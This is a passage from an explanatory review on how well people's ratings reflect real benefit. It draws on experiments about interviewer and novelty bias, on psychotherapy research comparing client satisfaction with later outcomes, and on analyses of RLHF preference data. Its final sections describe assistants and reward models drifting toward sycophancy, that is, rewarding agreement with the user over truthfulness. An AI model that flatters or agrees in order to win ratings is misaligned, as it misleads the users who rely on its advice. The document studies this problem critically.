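If the novelty explanation is right, current AI assistants should still benefit from politeness. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) expect this because chatbots are still an emerging technology and give far more social cues than a desktop computer. They did not test this prediction, but they did show 327 German-speaking students several conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a user who had asked how much longer the cafeteria would be open found it already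 closed and sarcastically thanked the chatbot for sending her there. Participants expected the chatbot to recognise this kind of sarcasm, even though it had no way of knowing what had gone wrong. People who credit a chatbot with that much understanding might well hesitate to criticise it directly. However, neither Heyselaar nor Petrasch and Jucks had a language model ask for its own rating, so we can only guess at the size of the politeness bias for today's assistants.

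Differences in social behaviour don't always appear in ratings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview in which the same recorded voice asked ten questions. Half believed the interviewer was a person and half believed it was a computer program. Those who believed it was a person smiled more and filled more silences, but the two groups' ratings of the interviewer did not differ detectably. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

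Good news had a clearer effect. At the end of the interview, the voice told half the students that they had got the job and the other half that they had not, regardless of what they had said. Those told they had got it rated the interviewer as more likeable and more expert, whether they thought it was a person or a program. Politeness doesn't explain the difference, since everyone filled in the same form in the same way. The result suggests that people see a source as more competent when its verdict pleases them, which would have to be true for an assistant to benefit from flattery.

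### The interviewer's own product

The bias can be much larger when the rater is face to face with someone who has a stake in the answer. In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) held two- to three-minute interviews with 450 men in Bangalore, India: 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, in random order, and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She mentioned that one of the phones used her new video player.

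Of the 200 men in this experiment, 103 preferred the clip on the interviewer's player, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. That is a ratio of 2.5 to 1 among those with a preference. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those preferences would score the interviewer's clip 0.92 higher, even though the two clips were identical.

Two women, both graduate students, conducted the interviews. One was a white foreigner and the other an Indian who had grown up in the neighbourhood. The drivers spoke little English, so the local interviewer translated for the foreign one. When the foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through her, the bias rose to 5 to 1.

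For the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither clip as her own, only 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the bad one. In the other interviews, she said the bad clip was running on her player.

| Participants | Interviewer | Her clip | Preferred her clip | Preferred the other | No difference |
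|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | Identical | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local | Identical | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students | Foreign | Identical | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students | Local | Identical | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | Worse | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Drivers | Local | Worse | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Students | Foreign | Worse | 10 | 38 | 2 |

With the foreign interviewer, 27 drivers preferred the bad clip and 19 the good one. That lead could be chance, but the rise from the 4 who preferred the bad clip with the local interviewer could not. This differential bias was strong enough to change which player looked better. A company that sent only the foreign interviewer would have concluded that the bad player was at least as good, while one that sent only the local interviewer would have leaned towards the good player.

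Dell and colleagues could not tell whether the foreigner's higher social status or the presence of a second person caused the extra bias among drivers. The evidence for that extra bias is also weaker than the headline ratios suggest, because the difference between the two interviewers was not statistically significant when the clips were identical and only just significant when one was worse. Foreigners would also not have the same effect everywhere. Dell and colleagues cite research in rural Kenya, where outsiders may meet with suspicion.

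Many participants gave detailed reasons for their choice. One student who had watched two identical clips said the interviewer's had a better frame rate and sharper resolution. Dell and colleagues think such participants believed what they said, but the participants could also have chosen out of kindness and found a reason afterwards. Either way, a thoughtful comment next to a high rating is poor evidence that the rating is accurate.

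Psychotherapy clients are in a similar position to these drivers when they rate a therapist who they know will read the form. So are people who test a chatbot for the researcher who built it. But most users of a commercial assistant never meet anyone from the company.

### "New" and "AI" as labels

Dell's interviewers described the player as both new and their own, and the word "new" can shift preferences by itself. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers balanced the order and the assignment of labels across participants.

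Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". This maximum overstates the typical effect and may not be the figure for chatbots. Participants rated search engines up to 7.1% higher when they were labelled "new". Their chatbot ratings followed their preference, not the label, and they rated the preferred version up to 11.6% higher than the other.

The larger percentage doesn't measure the label's effect on chatbots, because people would give a higher rating to the chatbot they preferred whatever their reason for preferring it. The two chatbots worked identically, so better engineering can't explain the preference. A company that found a difference this large between two versions of an assistant might easily mistake it for a real improvement.

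The label also slightly affected people's performance. They missed the target 9.7% less often with the mouse labelled "new" and made up to 7.2% fewer errors on the keyboard labelled "new". Participants who were more comfortable with technology were just as susceptible to the bias in their judgements. The most direct remedy is to hide the label, as Arena does.

Telling people that a product uses AI can have a similar effect, which researchers compare to a placebo. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had participants solve word puzzles in two experiments, with 369 and 100 people. Some believed an adaptive AI was supporting them, though nobody received any help. These participants expected to do better, and they still thought so after finishing the puzzles. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this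 one will do the same* (2023), participants responded faster and performed better with a sham AI, even though researchers had told them it would make them perform poorly.

However, high expectations don't always last once people use the product. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round, a pop-up announced that AI would correct their movements. In another, they rested a hand on a fake sensor that supposedly adjusted the mouse to their heart rate and perspiration. The researchers staged a small error during the setup to make the deception believable.

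The students expected to do better in both of these rounds than with the plain mouse. After each round, though, they rated usability and workload about the same, and their speed and accuracy did not differ. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed small ones. People can also judge a mouse well because they see at once whether each click has hit its target. Someone who receives advice about a family quarrel gets no immediate feedback like this, so expectations could have more influence on how they rate the advice.

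Von Felten and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. Players found games more immersive when they believed AI was involved, but readers rated stories more highly when they believed a human had written them. Studies of productivity tools found no difference on standard usability and workload questionnaires. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports that, in surveys of more than 1,000 US adults, products described as using artificial intelligence were less popular.

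The effect of the AI label matters little when a company compares two versions of its own assistant, because users know that both are AI. It matters more in a study that compares a chatbot with a human adviser or a printed leaflet, because only the chatbot group has the expectations that come with AI.

### How large demand effects are on average

Single experiments can mislead, because a striking bias is more likely to become famous than a weak one. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, gives a broader estimate by combining 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers varied what they told participants about the expected result. On average, the hints moved responses in the hinted direction by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31).

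An effect of 0.21 standard deviations is usually considered small. On a five-point scale, it amounts to about a fifth of a point if individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. But it can decide close comparisons. If two answers are equally good and a hint raises people's opinion of one by this much, the favoured answer would win about 56% of the time, assuming the two opinions otherwise vary independently. Arena's top model would beat the model in twenty-second place at roughly the same rate.

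The effect also varies widely between studies. Coles and colleagues estimate that in a new study it could plausibly range from 0.89 standard deviations in the hinted direction to 0.46 in the opposite direction. Their figures imply that about a quarter of true effects run against the hint, which Orne suspected might happen when a cue is too obvious. A researcher therefore can't correct a set of ratings by subtracting the average effect of 0.21.

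Most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested students in person, and the effects were smaller online. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,252 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some first read that the researchers expected people to give more than usual, some read that the researchers expected people to give less, and some read neither.

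The hints changed what people believed about the study but hardly changed how much they gave. Among those who read that people would give more, 57% thought the researchers had predicted generous gifts, compared with 14% of those who read no hint. The group told that people would give more gave an average of 35 cents, while the group without a hint gave 32 cents and the group that read the opposite hint gave 31. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

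In another of the experiments, participants rated their feelings towards a social group on a 100-point scale before and after an exercise meant to change those feelings. A hint that the researchers expected an improvement altered the change in ratings by only about a tenth of a point, in the opposite direction to the hint. This makes it less likely that people resist hints about giving away money only because following them would cost money. Across the three experiments, hints to respond more strongly had an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.17.

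Other researchers have found similarly weak effects. The political scientists Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known survey experiments and told some participants the purpose, which did not change the results, according to Woodley and colleagues. Woodley and colleagues also describe a set of online economic games by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, in which a mild hint had no significant effect in 9 of 11 cases. Telling participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour had a consistent effect, from 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. But when another team used the same wording in four other tasks, the effects were small and inconsistent.

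De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this literature in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough, and that researchers can put bounds on the bias where doubts remain. They write mainly about economic experiments, where participants usually make choices with real money. None of Woodley and colleagues' participants had to judge the researcher's own work either. The weak effects online are therefore good evidence about hints but weaker evidence about the reluctance to criticise someone's work.

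The experiments suggest that a person who knows what the researcher hopes for, but never meets the researcher, usually shifts a rating by at most about 0.2 standard deviations, and often by no measurable amount. A user who taps a thumbs-up alone at home is in a situation closer to this than to the interviews in Bangalore. The bias can be several times larger when researchers openly ask for a favour, or when the rater faces someone who made the product. In Dell and colleagues' study, a foreign interviewer raised the share of drivers who preferred the bad clip from 8% to 54%.

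The bias also depends on how easily people can see the difference in quality. Half of the students who met the foreign interviewer preferred her clip when the two clips were identical, but a fifth did when hers was plainly worse. Successive versions of an assistant are often hard to tell apart, especially in a single conversation, so even a modest bias towards one could determine which looks better.

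## Psychotherapy research: client ratings compared with later outcomes

The experiments on video clips and keyboards compared ratings with a quality that the researchers controlled. They did not follow the raters afterwards, since using a keyboard has little effect on a person's life. Psychotherapy researchers have collected both client ratings and later outcomes for decades. Clients talk about a personal problem with someone who tries to help, then fill in a form about how it went. Months or years later, researchers can find out whether those clients are still depressed, have been in prison or have died.

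### The questionnaires

Of the measures used in psychotherapy research, satisfaction scales are the most similar to a thumbs-up. The Client Satisfaction Questionnaire (CSQ-8) has eight four-option questions, for a total score between 8 and 32. Clients rate the quality of the service and how well it met their needs, and indicate whether they would come back or recommend it to a friend. They also rate whether the service helped them deal more effectively with their problems, which requires them both to notice a change and to judge what caused it.

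Alliance scales measure the relationship between client and therapist. *Responsible Relations* (Van Lotringen, Jeken and colleagues, 2021) explains the model behind most of them, in which the working alliance consists of agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on its tasks, and a bond of trust. The most common is the Working Alliance Inventory, with items such as "My work with my counselor is important to me." The Session Rating Scale measures similar things and takes about a minute. At the end of a session, the client makes a mark on each of four lines to show how far they felt heard, worked on what they wanted to work on, liked the therapist's approach and found the session right overall.

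Clients describe only their own condition on a symptom scale, so a client who is fond of the therapist can still report sleeping badly nearly every day. The PHQ-9, a common depression scale, lists nine symptoms, and the client marks how often each has occurred, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A total above 9 indicates clinically significant depression.

### Why alliance scores are so high

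Clients tend to rate the alliance near the top of the scale, often from the first weeks, and usually higher than their therapists do. Researchers call this clustering near the top a ceiling effect. In *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, Meier (2022) looked for it among people with less reason to be satisfied, using data from a trial of drug treatment for people on parole in six US cities. About three months into the trial, 316 participants rated both their counsellor and their parole officer on the same seven alliance items.

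Each of the seven items had five options, so the highest possible total was 35. The average was 27.1 for counsellors and 26.9 for parole officers, who had the power to help send these people back to prison. Both averages were about 1.3 standard deviations below the maximum, whereas in a normal distribution the gap is about 3. 44% of participants gave the same answer to all seven questions about their counsellor, usually a 4 or a 5. Only 17% gave the same answer to every question on an eight-item scale of negative feelings.

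If carelessness explained the repeated answers, clients should have repeated low answers as often as high ones, but they mostly repeated high ones. If they had wanted to make a good impression, they should have answered uniformly on every scale, including those about drug use and mood, but few did. Meier therefore favours a third explanation, that clients decide fairly suddenly that the relationship works, then answer every item from that overall impression.

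The argument against carelessness is convincing, but the argument against social pressure is weaker. It counts against a general wish to look good, which should affect all of a person's answers, but not against politeness towards a particular person. A parolee could be frank about heroin and a bad temper and still be kind about the counsellor, which would produce uniform, favourable answers only on the scales that rate a person. Meier found this pattern and acknowledges that the two explanations may be hard to separate. Some participants may also have doubted that their answers were confidential.

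The 13% who gave the maximum total could not record a better relationship later. If the seven answers express one impression, they contain little more information than a single answer would. The items agreed very strongly (a coefficient of 0.95), which statisticians usually take as a sign of a reliable scale, but a good overall impression would produce the same figure.

Ratings that are inflated for nearly everyone can still help to predict who will do well. Meier cites an analysis of the same trial in which parolees with higher alliance scores later used drugs less, had fewer arrests and spent fewer days in jail.

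Ceiling effects also occur in therapy that isn't face-to-face. Van Lotringen and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of therapy in which client and therapist communicated in writing, mostly through messages that the other person read later. Alliance ratings averaged 5.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 0.84, so the average was only 1.6 standard deviations below the maximum.

### Does it matter whether the therapist sees the answers?

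If clients give high scores out of politeness, they should give lower scores in private. *The Influence of Demand Characteristics and Social Desirability on Clients' Ratings* (Reese, Gillaspy and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 102 clients at two sites, who completed the Session Rating Scale after each of their first three sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each client to one of three procedures. Some filled in the form in front of the therapist and discussed it immediately. Others filled it in alone and discussed it at the next session. The rest filled it in alone, and the therapist never saw it.

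The scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, and they did not correlate with a questionnaire that measures people's tendency to present themselves favourably. Reese and colleagues concluded that neither the therapist's presence nor the knowledge that the therapist would read the form had inflated the ratings.

This experiment is the most direct test available of politeness in therapy ratings, and its result goes against what the interviews in Bangalore suggest. It is better evidence against a large effect than a small one. With about 34 clients in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two groups in a single session is nearly half a standard deviation. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, the average that Coles and colleagues found for hints about a study's purpose. The scale's maximum of 40 also makes inflation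 harder to detect, because a client who would give 38 in private can add only two points in public.

Clients may rate a therapist politely even when the therapist will never see the form, because those who expect to meet again next week may feel disloyal giving a low mark. The evidence on personality is also mixed. *Social Desirability, Formation of the Therapeutic Alliance, and Dyadic Adjustment* (2012), a thesis on couples therapy, found that men who scored higher on social desirability rated the alliance more highly, but found no such link among women.

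### How well the alliance predicts outcomes

The link between therapeutic alliance and outcome is one of the most consistent findings in psychotherapy research. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* (van Benthem, Spijkerman and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-analyses, with average correlations of 0.28 across 295 studies of adults and 0.17 across 62 studies of children and adolescents. According to van Lotringen and colleagues, the correlation is almost the same for therapy over the internet (0.275) as for therapy in person (0.278).

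Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. For adults, the correlation of 0.28 gives a share of about 8%, though researchers often round the correlation to 0.3, which gives 9%. For young people the share is about 3%. The rest comes from measurement error and everything else that affects recovery, such as how ill the client was.

A measure that explains only a small share of variance can still be useful. Suppose half of all clients do well. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.28 means that about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance do well, compared with 41% of the others. A clinic could reasonably use a low score as a reason to talk to the client, but it would often be wrong if it predicted recovery from the score.

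The correlation may also be too high, because in many studies the same client rates both the alliance and the outcome. Some people choose favourable answers on any form, which makes the two measures agree even if the alliance has no effect on recovery. For example, if this habit accounts for 10% of the variation in each measure, it adds 0.10 to the correlation. Without it, an observed correlation of 0.28 would fall to about 0.20, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. Early improvement can also raise the correlation, since clients who already feel better by the fourth session may rate the therapist highly for that reason.

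Ceiling effects and careless answers, on the other hand, weaken a correlation, so the true link could be stronger than 0.28. Outcomes that clients don't report themselves, like the parolees' arrests, are valuable because a tendency to give generous ratings can't affect them.

Using the ratings to compare therapists raises a separate problem. Van Benthem and colleagues studied 203 clients aged 13 to 23 and their 61 therapists in Dutch youth services. Clients and therapists rated the alliance immediately after the first session, and four months later the researchers checked whether each client's mental health problems or substance use had fallen below a set threshold.

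The odds of a good outcome were about 10% higher for each additional point a client gave on a rating scale from 12 to 60 (95% confidence interval 4% to 16%). But this link came entirely from differences between clients. Which therapist a client saw explained only 0.8% of the variation in ratings, and therapists with higher average ratings did not have better outcomes (odds ratio 0.98 per point, interval 0.89 to 1.09).

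The ratings therefore helped identify which clients would do well, but not which therapists were better. A company comparing two versions of an assistant is like someone comparing therapists. It may find that satisfied users fare better and wrongly conclude that the version with more satisfied users is better. Van Benthem and colleagues had an average of only 3.3 clients per therapist, too few to measure any one therapist's average rating well, and an earlier study did find that therapists' average ratings predicted outcomes. But in all the studies of this type they reviewed, the therapist accounted for less than 9% of the variation in clients' ratings.

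Client and therapist also barely agreed about the same session. After removing each therapist's general rating habits, the correlation between their ratings was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. These habits accounted for 44% of the variation in therapists' ratings, so a therapist's score for a client depended heavily on how that therapist rated clients in general.

### "Did it help?" and the hello-goodbye effect

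To find out whether therapy helped, a clinic can ask the client directly or compare symptoms before and after treatment. The direct question is hard to answer because the client has to remember how bad things were at the start, notice how they are now, and estimate how they would have been without the therapy. Clients can only guess at the last of these, and those who liked their therapist can easily credit the therapy for any improvement.

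Comparing two symptom scores avoids the problem of memory, because the client describes only the present each time. But the motives that shape the client's answers can change between the two occasions. In the 1940s the psychologist Starke Hathaway described what researchers now call the hello-goodbye effect. People tend to present their troubles at their worst when they arrive, to show that they deserve help, and to present themselves at their best when they leave, out of gratitude or to show that the effort was worthwhile.

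Suppose a client's honest depression score would be 16 at the start of therapy and 13 at the end. If she reports 18 and then 11, she appears to improve by 7 points when she really improved by 3. Each answer is off by only two points, but the errors add up because they go in opposite directions. A study that records a user's distress immediately before and after a chat with an assistant can produce the same exaggeration within half an hour.

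Even honest scores can't show that the therapy caused the change. People usually seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later without it. To estimate the therapy's effect, researchers need an untreated comparison group, preferably chosen at random.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The longest-running trial of this kind began in Massachusetts in the 1930s. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, wanted to find out whether a friendly adult could keep boys out of crime. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville. About half of the boys chosen were "difficult" and half were "average", so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent.

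Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics and matched them into 325 pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor, and the other received nothing. The program started in June 1939. Wartime shortages forced it to drop 72 pairs in 1942 and to close in 1945.

*Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that counsellors visited the 253 boys who stayed in the program an average of twice a month for five and a half years. Over half the boys had tutoring, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. Counsellors also took the boys swimming and to local sports matches, and advised their families.

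Joan McCord, a criminologist, traced the participants in the 1970s, when they were in their forties and early fifties. Her team found records for 494 of the 506 men and obtained interviews or questionnaires from 343. NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995) reports that about two thirds of the counselled men said the project had been helpful and had improved their lives. This share can only cover men who were alive and willing to answer. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's son and her research assistant, who helped to find the men, also remember them speaking warmly of the project. Some of the men said that they would have gone to prison without their counsellors.

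The official records did not support this. In McCord's results, first published in 1978, counselled men who had committed a crime were more likely than uncounselled offenders to have committed a second. The counselled men also had more symptoms of alcoholism, more signs of mental illness, less prestigious jobs and more early deaths. In a fuller analysis in 1981, McCord counted a man's outcome as undesirable if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. This applied to 42% of the counselled men and 32% of the others. Treating the two groups as independent samples of 253 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 percentage points for the difference.

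| Follow-up | Outcome | Counselled | Not counselled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Had appeared in court | 96 of 325 | 92 of 325 |
| 1956 | Had a conviction for a serious crime | 107 of 253 | 95 of 253 |
| 1975–79 | Undesirable outcome, as McCord defined it | 42% | 32% |
| 2016–18 | Had died | 220 of 235 | 210 of 235 |

The other follow-ups were less alarming. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, report that neither of the first two found a significant effect on crime, and a few results favoured the program. By 1948, for instance, 8 counselled boys had gone to institutions for older or adult offenders, compared with 15 of the others. In the latest follow-up, 72 years after the program ended, the counselled men's risk of having died was 1.05 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). Deaths before age 40 did not differ significantly either (18 in one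 group and 14 in the other).

There are also reasons to doubt how much of the harm the program caused. Brothers went into the same group, so not every boy was assigned by his own coin toss. When the organisers dropped pairs in 1942, one criterion was how well the boy cooperated with his counsellor, which they could judge only for boys who had one. Welsh and colleagues cite a comparison of the two groups before treatment in which 19 of 20 characteristics slightly favoured the boys without counsellors. Fathers were absent in 31% of the counselled boys' families and 23% of the other boys' families, but more of the other boys had unemployed fathers.

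McCord first suggested that the program had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to fulfil those expectations. Later she found evidence that most of the harm occurred among boys who had gone to summer camp, where they may have learned bad habits from one another. But counsellors had chosen which boys to send, and may have picked those already more likely to get into trouble.

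Whether or not the program harmed the boys, three decades of records showed no benefit from it, despite the men's gratitude. Their praise could still have been sincere. They accurately remembered that someone had been kind to them, but they had no way to check their belief that the program had helped. A man who believed his counsellor had kept him out of prison knew nothing about the boy assigned to the control group by the same coin toss, who was about as likely to have stayed out.

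The men also gave these opinions roughly thirty years after the program, so they were not immediate ratings. By then the men knew how their lives had gone, but not how their lives would have gone without the program. A developer who asks users a month later whether an assistant's advice helped would face the same difficulty.

### Debriefing after trauma or childbirth

Debriefing is a single session, held soon after a frightening event, in which a trained person talks with the patient about what happened and how it felt, and explains common reactions. It is closer in length to a conversation with an AI assistant than five years of mentoring is. Hospitals and emergency services adopted it widely in the 1980s and 1990s on the theory that expressing distress early would prevent it from lasting.

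*Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression after operative childbirth* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) tested debriefing with 1,041 women in Melbourne who had given birth by caesarean section, forceps or vacuum extraction. Half had a session with a midwife before leaving hospital, and the other half received the usual care. Of the women who had the session, 94% called it helpful or very helpful.

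Six months later, 917 of the women completed a depression questionnaire. In the debriefed group, 17% scored as depressed, compared with 14% in the other group. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.77. If the true rate without debriefing is 14%, this interval implies a rate of about 12% to 22% with debriefing. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit, no effect or moderate harm. The debriefed women also scored worse on seven of eight measures of general health, though only one difference was statistically significant.

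The 94% of women who found the session helpful may have been right. A woman may find it helpful to learn why the doctors decided on an emergency caesarean, even if this doesn't affect her later mood. But the hospital wanted the session to prevent depression, and the women's approval was not evidence that it did.

Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological debriefing for road traffic accident victims*, found clearer signs of harm. They randomly offered debriefing to some of 106 people in hospital after road accidents. Three years later, the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more anxiety as car passengers than the others. Among patients who had been highly distressed at the start, those who were debriefed still had symptoms, while the others had mostly recovered.

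Only about 60 of the patients took part in the three-year follow-up, so the size of the harm and the result for the most distressed patients are both uncertain. If that result is correct, debriefing was worst for the people who seemed to need it most. This may be because a single session revives a painful memory and ends before the distress subsides.

### Treatment that feels worse first

In exposure therapy, people also revisit frightening memories, but repeatedly and over many sessions. A client with post-traumatic stress disorder describes the event aloud in detail and goes back to safe places that they have been avoiding. The client is meant to learn that the memory is bearable and that the feared disaster doesn't happen. Early sessions can be very unpleasant, and a client who rates their mood immediately afterwards might well report feeling worse.

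The later results are good. *A meta-analytic review of prolonged exposure for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Powers, Halpern and colleagues, 2010) found that prolonged exposure had an average advantage of 1.08 standard deviations over control conditions at the end of treatment, so the average treated patient was doing better than 86% of control patients.

Patients who feel worse during therapy can still benefit from it. In *Does imaginal exposure exacerbate PTSD symptoms?*, Foa, Zoellner and colleagues (2002) studied 76 women with long-lasting symptoms after an assault. A minority had measurably worse symptoms when they began to relive the memory, but they benefited from the full treatment about as much as the others and were no more likely to drop out.

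A clinic that chose treatments by how clients felt right after a session could therefore keep debriefing and drop exposure. Asking about satisfaction instead of mood would make this mistake less likely, because therapists explain in advance why exposure is unpleasant, and a client who accepts the explanation can rate a miserable hour as a good session. But that rating would depend on trust in the explanation, and a client could also trust the explanation for a bad treatment.

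Discomfort is not a sign of quality either. Plenty of unpleasant advice is bad, and many useful sessions are pleasant. These trials show only that clients can feel bad at the end of a session and have a good result later, or feel good and have a poor one.

### Symptom reports as feedback

Clients' reports are still useful in progress feedback, a routine practice in many clinics. Clients fill in a short symptom scale before each session, and the therapist sees how the scores are changing. Some systems compare a client's scores with the usual course for similar clients and alert the therapist when the client is falling behind. The therapist can then ask what is wrong or change the treatment.

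*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration, and deterioration* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies covering 21,699 clients. Giving therapists feedback on their clients' progress improved symptoms by an average of 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). This means the average client whose therapist received feedback did better than about 56% of clients whose therapists did not. Clients in the feedback group were also slightly less likely to drop out.

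Client feedback doesn't help every service. In an earlier trial by van Benthem's team, adding it to the usual treatment improved neither outcomes after four months nor the alliance. Di Malta, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The Patient-Perceived Helpfulness of Measures Scale*, also note that feedback doesn't help all patients and that its effects on children and young people are unclear.

An effect as small as 0.15 also calls for caution because most of these trials measured symptoms by self-report, and clients who know their therapist is watching the scores may report more progress than they have made. Di Malta and colleagues interviewed 15 patients who had filled in symptom scales every week. One had used the forms to mislead the therapist, and another had given answers that reflected the score they wanted. The lower dropout rate is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on how clients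 fill in a form.

Clients' reports must contain some useful information, or using them could not produce even a modest benefit. The symptom scales work because clients report things they can observe, such as how they slept, and do so often enough for a trend to appear. A therapist can respond to a client's worsening scores without knowing why they are worsening. The men from Cambridge and Somerville, by contrast, had to judge how a program had affected their whole lives.

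Some clinics give clients a short scale about well-being in daily life along with the Session Rating Scale. The therapist can then see when a client likes the sessions but is not getting better, which a thumbs-up alone could not show.

### From therapists to assistants

The trials apply most directly to personal advice. Someone who asks an assistant about a divorce or a panic attack, like a therapy client, can't easily tell how things would have gone with different help. The gap between approval and benefit in the childbirth trial didn't depend on who the helper was, so there is no obvious reason to expect conversations with software to avoid it. The comparison is much weaker for a request to repair a spreadsheet, because the user can see at once whether the formula works.

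Reese and colleagues found no sign that clients gave higher scores when the therapist would see their answers, even though clients will meet the therapist again. This makes it less likely that users inflate their ratings much out of politeness to an assistant. Selection bias is likely to be more serious for assistants, because most users never give a rating, whereas therapy clients usually complete the form as part of their treatment.

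A good alliance may also help in therapy by keeping clients coming back for exposure sessions they would rather avoid. Users will also return to an assistant they like, but unless it asks them to do something difficult, the bond may not help them in this way. A correlation of 0.28 between alliance and recovery is therefore weak grounds for expecting a warmer assistant to be more useful. Trials of chatbots designed to improve well-being provide more direct evidence.

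The largest difference between psychotherapy and RLHF is how the ratings are used. A therapist may change a little after reading a satisfaction form, but also has professional training, supervisors and a memory of how earlier clients fared. RLHF adjusts an assistant over thousands of steps toward whatever raises its predicted rating. The therapists in these studies were never optimized for ratings in this way, so the studies can't show how far ratings and outcomes would diverge under such optimization.

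Cabot needed a decade to recruit and treat a few hundred boys, but companies already assign versions of an assistant at random to very large numbers of users. Some weeks later, they could ask a sample of users from each group about sleep, mood or the state of a quarrel, without mentioning the assistant. They could then compare the groups' answers directly, and no user would have to guess what the other version would have done.

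## What raters reward in the preference data used for training

A preference dataset contains only prompts, pairs of answers and a record of which answer the rater chose. Researchers therefore can't compare ratings with later outcomes, as psychotherapy researchers could with their clients. But they can find out which features made raters more likely to choose an answer, and then ask whether those features serve users.

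### From choices to features

The usual method has two steps. First, researchers label each pair of answers on a list of features, such as which answer is more polite or closer to the user's own opinion. A language model normally does the labelling, since a dataset can hold tens of thousands of pairs. The researchers then fit a logistic regression, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap built up from the features:

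P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …)))

Each *f* is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The regression estimates each coefficient *c* from the recorded choices.

Suppose the coefficient is 0.24 for agreeing with the user and 0.16 for being truthful. If answer A differs from answer B only in agreeing more with the woman who quarrelled with her sister, a rater chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.24)), or 0.56. If A is also less truthful, A's advantage falls to 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 and the probability to 0.52. So raters who value truth can still choose the less truthful answer slightly more often than not.

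A coefficient describes an association, with the other features on the list held equal. If knowledgeable answers tend to sound confident and nobody labelled knowledge, the analysis attributes the preference for knowledge to confidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) takes a more direct approach, altering answers to vary a chosen feature and comparing people's choices with those of reward models. If a reward model follows the feature more closely than people do, the paper treats this as a sign that training has exaggerated a weak pattern in the data.

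The regression also cannot measure raters' preferences for features on which the answers never differ. If both answers in every pair were equally flattering, for example, no analysis could show whether raters like flattery. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to discuss values with a model. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to express different values, so annotators chose between different kinds of advice.

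### Agreement with the user

The founding study of sycophancy in preference data is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features. A regression on these comparisons correctly predicted which answer the rater preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model Anthropic had trained on the same data.

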